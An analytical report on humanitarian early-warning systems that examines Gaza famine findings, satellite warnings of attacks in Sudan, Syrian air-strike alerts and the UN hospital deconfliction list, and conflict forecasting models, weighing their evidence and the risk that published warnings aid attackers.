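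Food that crosses the border may also never reach the people who need it. The officials of 2008 explicitly left distribution inside Gaza out of their model. In 2025, according to the committee, hungry people or armed groups intercepted much of the UN's food on the way. The committee estimated that 1,394 calories per person per day were available, even on the optimistic assumption that everyone had equal access. COGAT blamed aid organisations for failing to collect food from the crossings, which may help explain the hunger but does not show that people received the food. *Food supplied to Gaza during seven months of the Hamas-Israel war*, an Israeli academic study by Fliss-Isakov and colleagues that COGAT cites, found that supplies in early 2024 exceeded minimum needs in every month except February, but noted that there were no reliable data on access or consumption.

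In court, by contrast, Israel argued that it had no duty to establish how much aid Gaza needed, according to a 2025 letter published by the Israeli human rights group HaMoked.

### The famine determination of August 2025

On 22 August 2025 the Famine Review Committee found Famine with reasonable evidence in Gaza Governorate, which includes Gaza City. It projected that Famine would spread to Deir al-Balah and Khan Younis by the end of September. It did not classify North Gaza because it lacked evidence, although it thought conditions there were similar or worse. Reuters (2025) reported that about 514,000 people were already in famine.

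No food entered Gaza between 2 March and 19 May. Arm measurements showed that malnutrition among young children in Gaza Governorate had passed the 15% famine threshold, and the rate was doubling about every four weeks. The committee had no survey of deaths for the period, so it inferred that mortality had also passed the famine threshold.

Israel denied that there was a famine and asked the IPC to retract the report. Israel's most detailed criticism came from COGAT and the foreign ministry in September. They also accused two committee members of political bias, but accepted that the report should be judged on its merits.

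The IPC had already used the 15% threshold for arm measurements in Sudan, so some critics were wrong to call it new or lowered for Gaza. It is fair to question whether it is equivalent to the 30% threshold for weight and height. The committee relied on nine surveys from Jordan, Iraq and Yemen, in which the median malnutrition rate was 1.9 times as high by weight and height as by arm measurement. The Israeli critique compared the measures country by country and used a ratio of about 1.3 to argue for a threshold of 23%. But the median rate in those surveys was only about 2%, far too low to reveal much about famine. Two of the researchers behind the data had earlier advised against converting one measure into the other at all, which counts against the 23% threshold as much as the 15% one.

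In December 2025, the IPC Famine Review Committee replied in *Additional Considerations from the Famine Review Committee Relating to Gaza Analyses* that it had never relied on arm measurements alone. It had applied the same threshold in all five of its Gaza reviews, and in four of them it had not classified malnutrition in the highest phase.

The full July data, covering more than 15,700 children, gave a malnutrition rate of 12.2%, below the threshold. The committee had divided the month in two to follow a rapid change, and used a later dataset than the one in its annex. The Israeli critique objected that the later dataset moved a group of about 3,560 children with a low malnutrition rate from late July to early July, which made the increase look steeper. The committee replied that staff often upload records late and that it had sorted them by date of measurement. This could account for the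 change, but the reply does not discuss those children specifically.

Both sides also saw bias in which children were measured. Clinics may attract malnourished children, which would make the rate too high. But many screenings excluded children already in treatment, and many of the children measured were receiving supplementary food. The committee judged that the rate was probably too low overall. Only a random survey could settle this. Aid groups planned one during the ceasefire of early 2025, but fighting resumed before they could carry it out. COGAT says the IPC never asked to bring in staff for surveys. Alex de Waal told the BBC that Israel was blocking aid groups from gathering data and then criticising the data for being poor.

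Of two household surveys from July, one found very severe hunger in 36% of households and the other in 12%, on either side of the IPC's 20% threshold. The committee gave more prominence to the higher figure.

The evidence on deaths is the weakest part of the case for famine. In mid-August, Gaza's health ministry was reporting about six deaths a day from malnutrition, while by the Israeli critique's calculation a famine in Gaza City alone would cause 100 to 200 a day. The committee had already argued in its August report that the ministry missed deaths at home, and deaths from injury or disease to which malnutrition had contributed. This is plausible with so many hospitals out of action, and the IPC's rules permit such an inference. But missed deaths would have to explain a very large gap, so the finding on deaths is much less certain than the finding that people were short of food.

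### Alerts and supplies

The Israeli critique also calculated that earlier IPC projections implied about 80,000 deaths from malnutrition by March 2025, when the health ministry had reported 70. In December the committee described a recurring cycle in which restrictions on supplies led to more malnutrition, the IPC issued an alert, more food generally entered, and supplies fell again a few months later. The committee therefore counted a projection as a success if it prompted enough aid to prevent a famine. COGAT had argued in September that supplies often began to rise before the IPC published anything.

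An authority could use such alerts coercively by treating the IPC's famine threshold as a limit to stay below, easing restrictions only when a famine finding was near and tightening them once that risk had passed. The cycle would fit this explanation, but it would equally fit a government giving way to foreign pressure. The committee's account of the timing is not evidence of intent.

Conditions improved after a ceasefire in October 2025. In July 2026 the IPC attributed this to reduced fighting and Israel's decision to allow in more aid, but found that most people's food consumption was still inadequate (Arab News, *Food insecurity has improved in Gaza, but the gains are fragile*, 2026). COGAT rejected the report, citing aid deliveries and flaws in the method (Halabi, *'Severe conditions in Gaza'?*, 2026). The IPC also warned that more than two-thirds of the population could face acute hunger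 by the end of the year because aid agencies were running out of money (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Two-thirds of Gaza May Face Acute Hunger by Year-end Despite Improvements*, 2026). By October bakeries were closing, and the head of a bakery owners' association said that less flour was getting through the crossings (deHahn, *Famine warnings return to Gaza*, 2026).

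## Satellite warnings of attack in Sudan

The Satellite Sentinel Project published warnings of attacks in Sudan partly so that the attackers would read them. The actor George Clooney and John Prendergast, co-founder of the campaign group Enough Project, had the idea after visiting the disputed border region of Abyei in October 2010. Southern Sudan was about to vote on independence, and they feared the vote would restart a civil war. They hoped armies would not attack civilians if they knew the public could watch them by satellite.

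### From images to warnings

The Satellite Sentinel Project's *Making the World a Witness* covers the project's pilot phase, from December 2010 to June 2012. DigitalGlobe, a company with three high-resolution satellites, donated more than 300,000 square kilometres of images and photographed the places the project asked for. Staff and student volunteers at the Harvard Humanitarian Initiative, a research centre, produced the 28 reports that the project published. UN specialists led the image analysis until July 2011. The Enough Project gathered accounts from the ground and handled publicity. George Clooney and his charity, Not On Our Watch, contributed about $2 million.

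The Harvard team logged the time and coordinates of incidents reported by the news and aid agencies, and used clusters of incidents to decide where to point the satellites. They then compared new images with older ones of the same place. Nathaniel Raymond, who ran the operation, recalled in The Record's *Tracking atrocities in Sudan* that they did all this by hand, even using string on a laminated map to plot how far bombers could fly. They also learned to watch the areas that aid workers and peacekeepers could not enter, because troops were often massing there.

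Satellite images were easy to misread. The team once mistook a herd of longhorn cattle for a large body of infantry crossing a mountain pass, until a colleague from an imagery company recognised the animals. *While We Watched* (Raymond, Davies and colleagues, 2013) explains that the analysts worded their reports cautiously because they could not check on the ground what they saw in the images. After measuring an object, they would describe it as "consistent" with a particular type of tank, but never as "a tank".

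The forecasts rested mostly on military preparations. Before the invasion of Abyei, analysts saw the Sudanese army building raised, all-weather roads towards the region through areas without major oil production. Such roads would let tanks move during the rainy season. The army also built a fuelling facility at an airstrip, and later brought in attack helicopters. The project's account of its pilot phase describes these warnings, among others:

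| Warning | Date of warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Invasion of Abyei | Seven reports, January to April 2011 | The army seized Abyei town on 21 May |
| More attacks on civilians, as troops massed at El Obeid | 26 May 2011 | The army attacked Kadugli from 5 June |
| Attack on Kurmuk, in Blue Nile state | 23 September 2011 | The army took Kurmuk on 2 November |
| Encirclement of the Kauda Valley, in South Kordofan | 25 January 2012 | Bombing elsewhere in the state, but no recorded capture of the valley by June |

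This is an impressive record for a small team, but it is hard to score. The analysts gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score. The project's standard for issuing "human security alerts" was also loose. According to the Satellite Sentinel Project's *Siege* (2012), an alert meant that an armed group intended or was able to attack, detain or displace civilians, or to restrict their movement. An alert about ability could therefore be correct even if no attack came.

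The lead time for Abyei depends on which report counts as the warning. It was nearly two months by the project's account. Charlie Clements, who directed Harvard's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy, said six weeks in a statement carried by The World (2017), and Raymond later remembered two to three weeks. The images also could not have shown the invasion's immediate trigger, a reported ambush by southern forces of a Sudanese army convoy and its UN escort on 19 May. The analysts had correctly seen that the army was ready to invade, but that did not tell them when it would.

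### Whether publication deterred attacks

A public warning can deter an attack only if the attackers hear of it and expect consequences if they go ahead. Sudan's forces seemed to notice the project's reports. *Crisis Mapping Needs an Ethical Compass* (Global Brief, 2012), by Raymond and two colleagues, describes helicopter gunships that left an airbase within three hours of a report's release. The government denounced the project twice that day. Army units also camouflaged or covered their vehicles soon after the project revealed their positions.

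The helicopters may have had other reasons to leave, and the account comes from the project's own staff. But if the staff were right, the reports changed how the army behaved without making it call off its attacks. By September 2011, the analysts thought the army near Kurmuk was trying to hide the number and type of its vehicles. Such camouflage would have made later warnings less reliable.

The Kauda Valley warning is the only one in the table with no ground attack after it, so it is the best candidate for deterrence. The army may have held back because of the publicity. Or it may have met too much resistance from the rebels, or never planned the assault that the analysts expected. As with hunger projections, a warning that prevents what it predicts can look like a false alarm.

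Members of the project disagreed about how much it had achieved. Clements wrote in the introduction to the pilot account that the team had "unequivocally" changed the course of history. Raymond and colleagues, who had done the analysis, concluded in 2013 that the evidence did not show that the project had changed the consequences for armed groups or policymakers. Their judgement is more convincing because they had good reason to claim success. Ten years later, Raymond told The Record that he still had no method for measuring whether monitoring protected anyone.

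### The capture of the Chinese road workers

The report on the Kauda Valley may have helped one side to attack. On 25 January 2012, the Satellite Sentinel Project published images of new and raised roads around the valley, a stronghold of the rebel Sudan People's Liberation Movement-North (SPLM-N). *Satellites Show Government of Sudan Paving Way for Final Assault* (2012), the project's press release, presented the roadwork as preparation for an attack on the Nuba people. Three days later, SPLM-N fighters captured 29 Chinese road workers in the same state.

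The two sides gave different accounts of the capture. The rebels said they were holding the workers for their own safety after a battle with the army (Laessing and Abdelaziz, *Sudan rebels holding 29 Chinese workers*, 2012). The army denied that there had been a battle and said the rebels had attacked a Chinese construction company's compound and taken 70 civilians, most of them Chinese. The rebels later said they had destroyed an army convoy between the towns of Rashad and El Abbasiya (Space War, 2012). The state governor announced that troops had freed 14 of the workers (AFP, *Sudan army frees 14 'kidnapped' Chinese*, 2012).

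There are good reasons to suspect a connection. The rebels captured road workers in South Kordofan within days of the project drawing attention to roadwork in the Nuba Mountains. According to the project's analysis, the roads threatened the rebels' stronghold, so the rebels had a motive to stop the work. A road crew also moves slowly, so information about its location would still be useful after three days.

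But none of this shows that a rebel commander read the report, or that the captured crew was building one of the roads in the images. The rebels had been fighting in the state since June 2011 and could have found a construction site without satellites. Aid organisations reported that the SPLM-N took ten villages on the day the crew was captured, and an operation of that size was probably planned before the report came out. If the rebels' version is true, they were attacking a convoy, and the workers may just have been nearby.

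The staff's later assessments do not settle the question. In a Global Brief article published within weeks of the capture, they asked whether crisis mappers "unintentionally provide bad actors with very useful intelligence", but did not mention the workers. The account of the pilot phase and the 2013 assessment do not mention the workers either, although Raymond and colleagues did write that prediction had forced them to weigh the consequences of publishing when the warring parties were among their readers. The staff clearly recognised the danger, but the capture remains a possible rather than a documented case of coercive use.

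On 27 January 2012 the project reported that an army battalion at Toroge appeared to control the main route by which civilians were fleeing to the Yida refugee camp in South Sudan. The report described 80 to 90 tent-like structures, artillery and armoured vehicles. A month later, the rebels reportedly retook Toroge. Again, the order of events does not prove that the report helped them, and they already knew the place from having held it before.

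### What each reader learns

Toroge shows why a public warning can have military value even when it is meant only to protect civilians. A family on its way to Yida could learn which road to avoid. The army already knew where its battalion was, so it learned only that outsiders could see it. The rebels could learn roughly how large the garrison was and what weapons it had. The opposing force therefore learns the most from a report on troop positions, but if a report shows where civilians are hiding, their attackers may learn the most.

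The value of the information also depends on its age. An enemy may have no use for a week-old image of a moving column, but could probably still use one of a fortified camp or an airstrip. The project tried to publish quickly because civilians and governments needed time to respond. It had no system for alerting civilians directly, so it initially released its reports at about 7 a.m. in East Africa, when people in danger might hear of them through the news. Publishing quickly also made the reports more useful to armed groups.

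Sometimes the attackers already knew most of what the satellite images showed. In June 2011 the project confirmed that a large number of displaced people were sheltering beside the UN compound in Kadugli. Several thousand of them reportedly went missing later. But government forces already controlled the town and police had built up a base next to the compound, so neither needed a satellite image to find the people there. An image of families hiding in a remote valley would have been much more dangerous.

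Privacy International's *Satellite system for detecting human rights abuses may also provide help* argues that rapid public reports turn the observer into a participant and may help attackers refine their plans, but it gives no example of an attacker using reports this way. Brookings' *Satellite imagery augments power and responsibility of human rights groups* warns that if analysts misjudge the direction of an attack, people may flee into it.

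The project could have named the threatened places and left out the details of nearby troops. This form of aggregation would have given the rebels less useful information, but it would also have made the warnings harder for outsiders to check. Outside checks mattered because many people already saw the project as biased. The Enough Project, which published Harvard's reports, openly campaigned against Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir. Leaving out the details might also have weakened deterrence, since a commander may ignore a vague claim that someone is watching. And at Toroge, civilians needed to know exactly where the soldiers were.

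Raymond described the same dilemma to The Record in 2023. Analysts have to show suspected perpetrators that they are being watched, but "without giving them an intelligence advantage". He presented this as a continuing responsibility, not a problem his team had solved.

### Abyei and the lack of a response

Publicity was also meant to influence foreign governments. Jonathan Hutson, the Enough Project's communications director, told PBS that early warning would give people a chance to press policymakers for a quick response. Abyei was a good test of this idea, because the evidence was strong and peacekeepers were already there. The commander of the UN force in Sudan publicly confirmed that both sides had militarised the region. The journalist Rebecca Hamilton called the invasion "perhaps the most clearly forecast crisis in history".

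The army invaded anyway. Harvard's analysts estimated that about a third of the homes and municipal buildings in Abyei town had been razed. According to the UN, looters took 800 tonnes of food from UN agencies and aid groups, enough to feed 50,000 people for three months. Eight months later, when the project warned about the Kauda Valley, Clements complained that the international community had not heeded the warnings about Abyei.

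The analysts' reports reached the US president, the UN Security Council and dozens of members of Congress, but governments did not respond. Raymond and colleagues suggest several reasons. The appearance of bias may have made the reports easier to dismiss. Governments also had their own intelligence, including better satellite images, and the analysts could not tell whether it agreed with their own findings. They also did not know what would have persuaded a government to intervene.

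More evidence did not necessarily produce agreement either. In July 2011 the project published images of what it considered mass graves and body bags in Kadugli. Princeton Lyman, the US envoy to Sudan, said that the State Department could not confirm the graves, and he questioned the body bags. The project responded with another report that traced the burial of similar objects over time and documented the Sudanese Red Crescent's stock of white body bags. The evidence was improving, but by then the UN mission's mandate had expired, so its peacekeepers were withdrawing from Sudan.

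As with the two border crossings, lead time can favour those who use a warning for coercion. Rebels near a newly identified garrison can attack it with the troops they have, while a foreign government must judge the warning credible, find a legal basis for acting, and persuade others to contribute soldiers or money.

### El Fasher, 2024 and 2025

Raymond later became executive director of Yale University's Humanitarian Research Lab, which warned of the danger to El Fasher in 2024 and 2025. The lab had better tools than the Harvard team. Commercial satellites could now photograph a place several times a day, and heat sensors helped analysts find burning villages. The lab also worked more closely with governments. In 2023 it supported the US State Department in ceasefire talks between Sudan's army and the RSF. Its main task was to show aid agencies where there were attacks, roadblocks and people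 in need, and it also tried to identify where civilians could be in danger. Raymond said that mediators could share such findings with the warring parties as a basis for negotiation.

The threat to El Fasher was publicly known by June 2024, when the UN Security Council demanded in Resolution 2736 that the RSF end its siege of the city. The siege continued for another 16 months, and the IPC later found famine there. The RSF claimed full control on 26 October 2025. Satellite images then played a crucial part in uncovering atrocities committed during the takeover, according to AFP's *In Sudan, satellite images uncover atrocities in El-Fasher* (2025). This evidence came too late for the people who had already died, but Raymond told AFP that satellite images were the only way to monitor what was happening in the city.

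Keeping the warnings secret would probably not have saved El Fasher. The RSF had surrounded the city and knew that civilians were trapped inside, so it learned little from general warnings of an assault. It could, however, have used detailed images of escape routes to intercept people. A lack of information does not explain why the siege lasted so long after the Security Council's demand. Two years before the city fell, Raymond had told The Record that "information itself is no substitute for political will." Like Abyei, El Fasher needed governments willing to pressure the attackers or protect the people there.

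The lab continues to publish information that could have military value. In April 2026 it identified an Ethiopian army base at Asosa as a place where the RSF was receiving military assistance (Yale Humanitarian Research Lab, 2026). Diplomats could use that finding to press Ethiopia to end the assistance, but the Sudanese army could also use it to choose a target.

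## Air-strike warnings and hospital coordinates in Syria

In Syria, a company called Hala Systems tried to give civilians a few minutes' warning of air strikes, far less than the weeks governments had to respond to the warnings about Abyei. Its Sentry system predicted where a warplane would strike and warned the people there directly.

Over the same years, the UN kept a list of hospitals and other protected sites in Syria. It gave their coordinates to countries whose forces were fighting there, so that pilots would avoid them. The list recorded where buildings were and did not forecast what would happen to them. It can still be compared with the warning system, because some aid groups used both to protect their hospitals. Unlike the warning system, which sent information to people at risk, the UN list gave it to forces that could attack them.

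### How Sentry predicted a strike

Hala began developing Sentry in 2016. Until then, civilians had warned each other by walkie-talkie, and rescue workers had set off sirens by hand. The South China Morning Post's *The secret app known as 'Sentry'* describes how Hala recruited teachers, engineers and farmers as observers, some of them living near Syrian or Russian air bases. They watched the sky in eight-hour shifts and used a phone app to report each aircraft's location, direction and, if possible, type. Acoustic sensors hidden in trees and on tall buildings helped identify an aircraft's speed and model. Hala's software also searched social media and news sites for sightings.

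A server outside Syria combined these reports. If several credible reports described an incoming aircraft, the software joined them into a track and compared it with earlier flights. It then estimated the chance of a strike, the likely target and the time of arrival. The simplest version of this calculation would only count past cases. If 18 of 30 earlier jets on the same course had bombed a certain town, the estimated chance for the next one would be 60%.

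The lead time depended on how early someone saw the aircraft. A jet flying at 750 kilometres an hour covers 100 kilometres in eight minutes, so an observer near an air base was far more useful than one near the target.

Sentry then set off sirens in the threatened area and sent messages through Telegram, Facebook and other services, and radio stations repeated the warnings. Hospitals also had coloured lights, which *Hala Systems Outcome Case Study* (Hale, Poulson and colleagues, 2023) explains. Yellow meant that a plane was 25 to 50 kilometres away and might strike. Red meant that the hospital itself was probably the target. Blue meant that a strike had hit nearby and staff should expect casualties.

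Sensors may have played a smaller part than this description suggests. Hala developed its new remote acoustic sensor only to a proof of concept under a grant that ran to the end of 2020. Observers could also recognise things that a microphone would miss. On 4 April 2017 one of them, Mahmoud al-Hasna, overheard a squadron commander he had tracked for months and warned that the plane was carrying chemicals. Minutes later, warplanes dropped nerve gas on the town of Khan Sheikhoun and killed scores of people. Hala was still introducing Sentry at the time, and the company's co-founder John Jaeger did not know whether the warning had saved anyone.

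### The evidence that warnings saved lives

Published estimates of the warning time are similar. Hale and colleagues give more than eight minutes, the innovation foundation Nesta gives five to ten, and Hala's own prize entry on MIT Solve, *Hala Systems*, gives seven to ten. All three figures probably come from Hala, so their agreement is little evidence that they are right. Warning time is also a poor measure of accuracy, because a system that sounded the sirens after every take-off would give long warnings but many false alarms.

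Hurras, an organisation that ran schools in north-west Syria, told Hale and colleagues that Sentry had detected every attack on its schools in advance. For the second half of 2021, it reported one to five attacks a month, and a total of 75 alarms and 18 completed evacuations. That means at most 30 attacks over the six months, so more than half the alarms may have been false, unless one attack often set off alarms at several schools. Too many alarms can be dangerous. Some people stopped responding properly when warnings were frequent, which interviewees attributed to fatigue after years of air strikes.

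The casualty figures come from Hala. The company compared casualty rates in Eastern Ghouta and Idlib in 2017 and 2018 and concluded that timely warnings reduced deaths by 20% to 30%. It applied the lower figure to 2019 and 2020 and estimated that Sentry had saved 106 lives and prevented 363 injuries during the grant. A 20% reduction that saves 106 lives implies about 424 deaths with warnings and 530 without them, but nobody can observe how many people would have died without warnings.

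One of Hala's funders commissioned Hale and colleagues to assess the project, but their task did not include checking the company's method. That method could easily make the warnings look more effective than they were. Towns with sirens may also have had better shelters and rescue teams, and observers may have missed more planes during heavy offensives, when strikes were deadlier anyway.

The evidence that people acted on the warnings is better. Exigo, an evaluation firm, surveyed 3,033 people and found that 89% of those who received warnings did something in response, such as moving somewhere safer, warning others or looking for more information. The warnings therefore very likely did some good, since people are safer if they reach a basement in time. The 20% figure is much less certain. People in displacement camps often had no shelter to run to, and Sentry did not warn of artillery, mortars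 or missiles.

### Who else could use the alerts

Fighters lived in the same towns as civilians and could hear the same sirens. With eight minutes' notice, they could take cover, hide vehicles or prepare to fire at the plane. Hala could not exclude fighters without also excluding civilians, because the warnings went out by siren, radio and social media. Some of the radio stations were affiliated with the opposition. Hale and colleagues found no drawbacks for Sentry's users, but they did not examine whether armed groups benefited, so military use of the alerts is possible but undocumented.

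The Syrian and Russian air forces could also read the messages. Like the Sudanese army at Toroge, they learned mainly that somebody was watching them. But if warnings regularly followed take-offs from one base, the air forces could infer that observers lived nearby, which put the observers in danger.

Hala limited that danger by recruiting observers through trusted contacts, vetting and training them, and processing their reports abroad. Several observers still said that threats from pro-government militias were common. According to the South China Morning Post, there was no known case by 2018 of anyone deliberately targeting an observer, although air strikes also endangered the observers.

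Hala also had to guard against false reports. The morning after al-Hasna was killed in May 2018, staff received a plane sighting from his account. His seven-year-old son had picked up the phone and sent it, as he had seen his father do. The report was genuine, but a soldier with a captured phone could have sent a false one. Sentry required several credible reports to agree, which made such deception harder.

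The company gave different users different amounts of detail. It warned civilians and rescue workers of possible strikes, while diplomats, UN agencies, investigators and journalists could see maps and analysis through a separate product, Insight. According to MIT Solve, 109 people at 18 organisations used Hala's data and reports around 2020.

Some people at Hala and its funder hoped that Sentry might also discourage attacks. If warnings reduced deaths, commanders who wanted to kill civilians would have less reason to bomb them. Hale and colleagues call this conjectural and did not test it. Commanders could also have switched to artillery, which Sentry did not detect.

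### The UN's list of protected sites

The list worked on the opposite assumption, that armed forces would use information about hospitals to spare them. OCHA, the UN office that coordinates humanitarian aid, set up the system in 2014 and called it "deconfliction". Hamza's *Syria, Deconfliction of Humanitarian Facilities* reproduces the UN's later account of how it worked. Aid organisations could choose to submit the coordinates of their sites, and OCHA passed these on to the US-led coalition, Russia and Turkey without checking them. OCHA expected Russia to inform its ally, the Syrian government, and sent nothing to armed opposition groups.

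International law already protected the hospitals. The list was meant to help armed forces obey that law and to make it harder to claim they had bombed a hospital by mistake. By late 2018 it contained 778 sites in Syria, according to The Century Foundation, an American think tank. In April that year, twelve aid groups had added 60 clinics in the opposition-held north-west. The groups did not trust the Syrian or Russian governments, but hoped being open about the clinics' locations would deter attacks.

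Their choice was not entirely free, because many donors refused to support medical facilities that stayed off the list, according to Munzer al-Khalil, who headed the health authority in opposition-held Idlib. His account appears in *The UN Failed to Save Hospitals in Syria*, a New York Times investigation from the end of 2019 carried by Asharq Al-Awsat. The reporters identified 182 listed sites and found that Russian or Syrian attacks had damaged 27 of them, all hospitals or clinics, since April.

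### What the board of inquiry found

In August 2019 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, announced a board of inquiry into attacks on listed or UN-supported sites in the north-west. The three-member board had a mandate to examine seven incidents but dropped one, at a hospital in As-Suqylabiyah, because the hospital was neither listed nor UN-supported. Guterres published a summary in April 2020, but the full 185-page report stayed confidential, Courthouse News reported.

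The table combines findings from Hamza's extracts and UN News (2020). The finding on the school follows from Just Security's count of four "highly probable" attacks by the Syrian government.

| Site | Date in 2019 | Finding on responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Secondary school, Madiq Castle | 28 April | "Highly probable": Syrian government and/or its allies |
| Rakaya Primary Health Care Centre | 3 May | "Highly probable": Syrian government |
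| Kafr Nabutha Primary Health Care Centre | 7 May | "Plausible": Syrian government and its allies |
| Nayrab Palestinian refugee camp | 14 May | "Probable": armed opposition groups or Hayat Tahrir al-Sham |
| Kafr Nobol Surgical Hospital | 4 July | "Highly probable": Syrian government and/or its allies |
| Ariha child protection centre | 28 July | "Highly probable": Syrian government and/or its allies |

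The worst of these attacks, on the Nayrab camp, killed 11 people. The board blamed the government's opponents, including Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the Islamist group that dominated Idlib.

For Rakaya, Kafr Nobol and Ariha, the board qualified "highly probable" by adding that it did not have enough evidence for a conclusive finding. It made no findings on legal responsibility, and it could not visit the sites because the Syrian government did not answer its requests. The board also wrote "and/or its allies" rather than naming Russia.

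Syria told the UN in July 2019 that terrorists had taken over all health facilities in Idlib and turned them into military posts, prisons and weapons stores. The board found nothing to support this at Rakaya, where staff were still treating patients at the time of the strike.

The board also criticised the UN's OCHA for not consistently sending the coordinates to everyone who was supposed to receive them, not always asking for an acknowledgement, and having no written procedure for responding when someone hit a listed site. The board could not establish whether the Syrian government had received the list. It recommended that OCHA notify all parties directly, including the government, unless an aid group asked it to withhold a site for security reasons.

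The Syria Justice and Accountability Centre objected that notifying the government directly would give more information to the likely attackers. Its *UN Fails to Acknowledge Own Failures in Hospital Attacks Inquiry* also points out that the board did not try to find out whether the list had helped anyone choose targets. Direct notification would at least have made it harder for the government to deny knowing where the hospitals were. But after eight years of attacks on health facilities, there was little reason to think that fear of being caught in a lie would stop the bombing.

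### Whether attackers used the list

Many Syrian health workers believed that the list was being used to choose targets. Another New York Times investigation, SBS's *12 Hours. Four Syrian hospitals bombed. Evidence reveals one culprit*, gives that suspicion some support. It reports that Russian pilots bombed four hospitals within 12 hours on 5 and 6 May 2019, and that all four were on the list. In a radio recording, a Russian controller gives a pilot the exact coordinates of one of them, the underground Nabad al Hayat hospital. Eight minutes later, the pilot reports releasing the weapons. Mark Lowcock, then the UN's relief chief, told the Security Council that many listed sites that were not hospitals had not been attacked.

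This is strong evidence that Russia bombed hospitals deliberately, but it does not show how the air force found them. Local journalists were already filming Nabad al Hayat because they expected an attack, so its location was hardly secret. Attackers had also found hospitals before more of them were added to the list. Aid groups said that at least ten medical facilities in Idlib were targeted in February 2018, two months before the groups submitted coordinates (ReliefWeb).

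Mistakes in the list are better evidence of whether the attackers used it. One hospital bombed in May 2019 was listed at the coordinates of an unrelated building about 765 metres away. In November an air strike led reporters to a health centre whose listed position was wrong by about 240 metres. If the attackers hit what they were aiming at, they must have had better information than the list, although they could still have used it to find the general area.

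The attack on the Nayrab camp also fits poorly with the idea that attackers used the shared coordinates to choose targets. OCHA had sent the camp's coordinates to Turkey and the US-led coalition, and the board found no sign that the coordinates had reached the armed groups it thought responsible.

Hamza al-Khatib, who ran the last hospital in besieged Aleppo, refused to share its location and believed this was why it survived. One surviving hospital is weak evidence, because doctors whose unlisted hospitals were destroyed might disagree. A better test would compare how often attackers struck listed and unlisted hospitals of similar size in the same areas. Without that comparison, the use of the list for targeting remains an allegation, though the list's failure to protect hospitals in the north-west is well documented.

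### Short-lived alerts and lasting coordinates

The strongest objection to the list is that a hospital, like the fortified camps in Sudan, stays in one place, so its coordinates remain useful to an attacker. This objection holds even without proof that anyone misused the list. OCHA had sent Russia accurate coordinates for Rakaya, Ariha and Kafr Nabutha about four, ten and fourteen months before the attacks that the board examined, and nobody could take them back when the truce in the north-west collapsed. A Sentry alert, by contrast, lost most of its value within minutes, and it mainly concerned a plane whose commander already knew where it was going.

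But an alert's short life limits what people can do with it. Eight minutes may be enough to get children under their desks or patients into a basement, but not to move a hospital. An alert also does nothing to stop the strike, whereas a list of coordinates can prevent one if the armed forces that receive it want to avoid hospitals. Lowcock said that a similar system in Yemen had largely protected aid operations from accidental harm. Lists are therefore most useful for preventing mistakes, while alerts can still help when an attack is deliberate.

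From September 2019, OCHA helped to partly protect the list by letting aid groups choose which parties it would notify. This gave the decision to people closer to the danger, but it could not stop one recipient from passing the coordinates to another, and it came too late for sites that Russia already knew about.

Hala and its partners also held information that lasted longer than Sentry's alerts. Hala installed 426 warning devices at 261 locations, including hospitals, schools and markets, so it and its partners had to keep track of many places that attackers might want to find. Some facilities at first refused the devices because they feared a signal would reveal their position. Hala also kept an archive of flights and strikes, and it sold access to its data by subscription. The investment firm Verve Ventures describes the company as active in law enforcement, national security and defence.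 A promise about the alerts would not have covered the archive, although there is no evidence that anyone used the Syrian records to harm civilians.

Deleting such records would have protected observers and hospitals but made later investigations harder. The New York Times reporters relied on logs from flight spotters who warned civilians, but did not say whether the logs came from Hala. According to the logs, Russian jets were above all four hospitals when the bombs fell.

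## Open and restricted publication: VIEWS, UNHCR and the Danish Refugee Council

Hala gave the public a few minutes' warning and kept its maps and analysis for selected users. Researchers and aid agencies that forecast conflict or displacement months ahead have made different choices about what to share. VIEWS, a conflict forecasting system run by Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), publishes all its forecasts. UNHCR has published some results and kept others for its staff. The Danish Refugee Council publishes national totals but is more cautious about sharing local forecasts.

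| Model | What it forecasts | Finest resolution | Horizon | Public material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIEWS | Deaths in fighting that involves a government | Squares about 55 km wide | 1 to 36 months | All forecasts, code and method |
| Jetson (UNHCR) | Arrivals of displaced people | 18 regions of Somalia | 1 to 3 months | Three levels of expected arrivals, on a website |
| CLIFDEW-GRID (UNHCR) | Range of displaced people per month | Squares about 55 km wide | Up to 6 months | Method and test results |
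| Foresight (Danish Refugee Council) | Total displaced people | Countries | 1 to 3 years | Yearly forecasts and method |
| AHEAD (Danish Refugee Council) | Displaced people in an area | Provinces and districts | 3 to 4 months | Method, code and replication data |

### VIEWS

VIEWS, the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System, has published monthly forecasts since 2018. Hegre, Allansson and colleagues, who introduced the system in the 2019 paper *ViEWS*, wanted it to be public and transparent and to cover every place equally. They therefore used only public data, even where private data might have improved the forecasts.

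The main input is the Uppsala Conflict Data Program's record of deaths in organised violence, which goes back to 1989. Each month the researchers add the latest events and run many models. One model may use only data on recent fighting, while others use data on the economy, political institutions or geography, such as the distance to a border or a diamond deposit. The researchers then combine the results into a single forecast.

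Uppsala University's *VIEWS* describes forecasts for every country up to three years ahead, and for squares of about 3,000 square kilometres in Africa and the Middle East. Each forecast gives an expected number of battle deaths. It also gives the probability of at least 25 deaths in a country that month, or at least one in a square, according to VIEWS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. The current model covers only fighting in which at least one side is a government, so it excludes massacres of villagers and battles between militias, although either could cause people to flee.

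The published record of accuracy is mixed. VIEWS correctly predicted seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six of the ten in 2023, according to PRIO (2025). Because wars tend to last, a fair test would compare these forecasts with the previous year's list, but PRIO gives no such comparison. The VIEWS forecast for 2026 put Ukraine first, with 28,300 battle deaths, and Sudan third, with 4,300. The forecast for Sudan had more than doubled in a month but was still well below the 7,200 deaths already recorded there for 2025.

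Simple methods are hard to beat in this field. VIEWS also ran a contest in which research teams forecast deaths from July 2024 to June 2025. PRIO (2025) reported that in February 2025 Conflictology, a simple benchmark supplied by VIEWS, was ahead of all the teams for both countries and grid squares.

Local forecasts can also be too broad. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) compares forecasts for the Kenya–Somalia border in the first half of 2023. VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 map squares, while a rival model, ShapeFinder, predicted that many in eight. Only seven squares had more than seven deaths. The VIEWS map looked much like a blurred map of the previous year's deaths. This is one example from a paper that favours ShapeFinder, but it suggests that a local commander would learn little from VIEWS about where fighting was likely.

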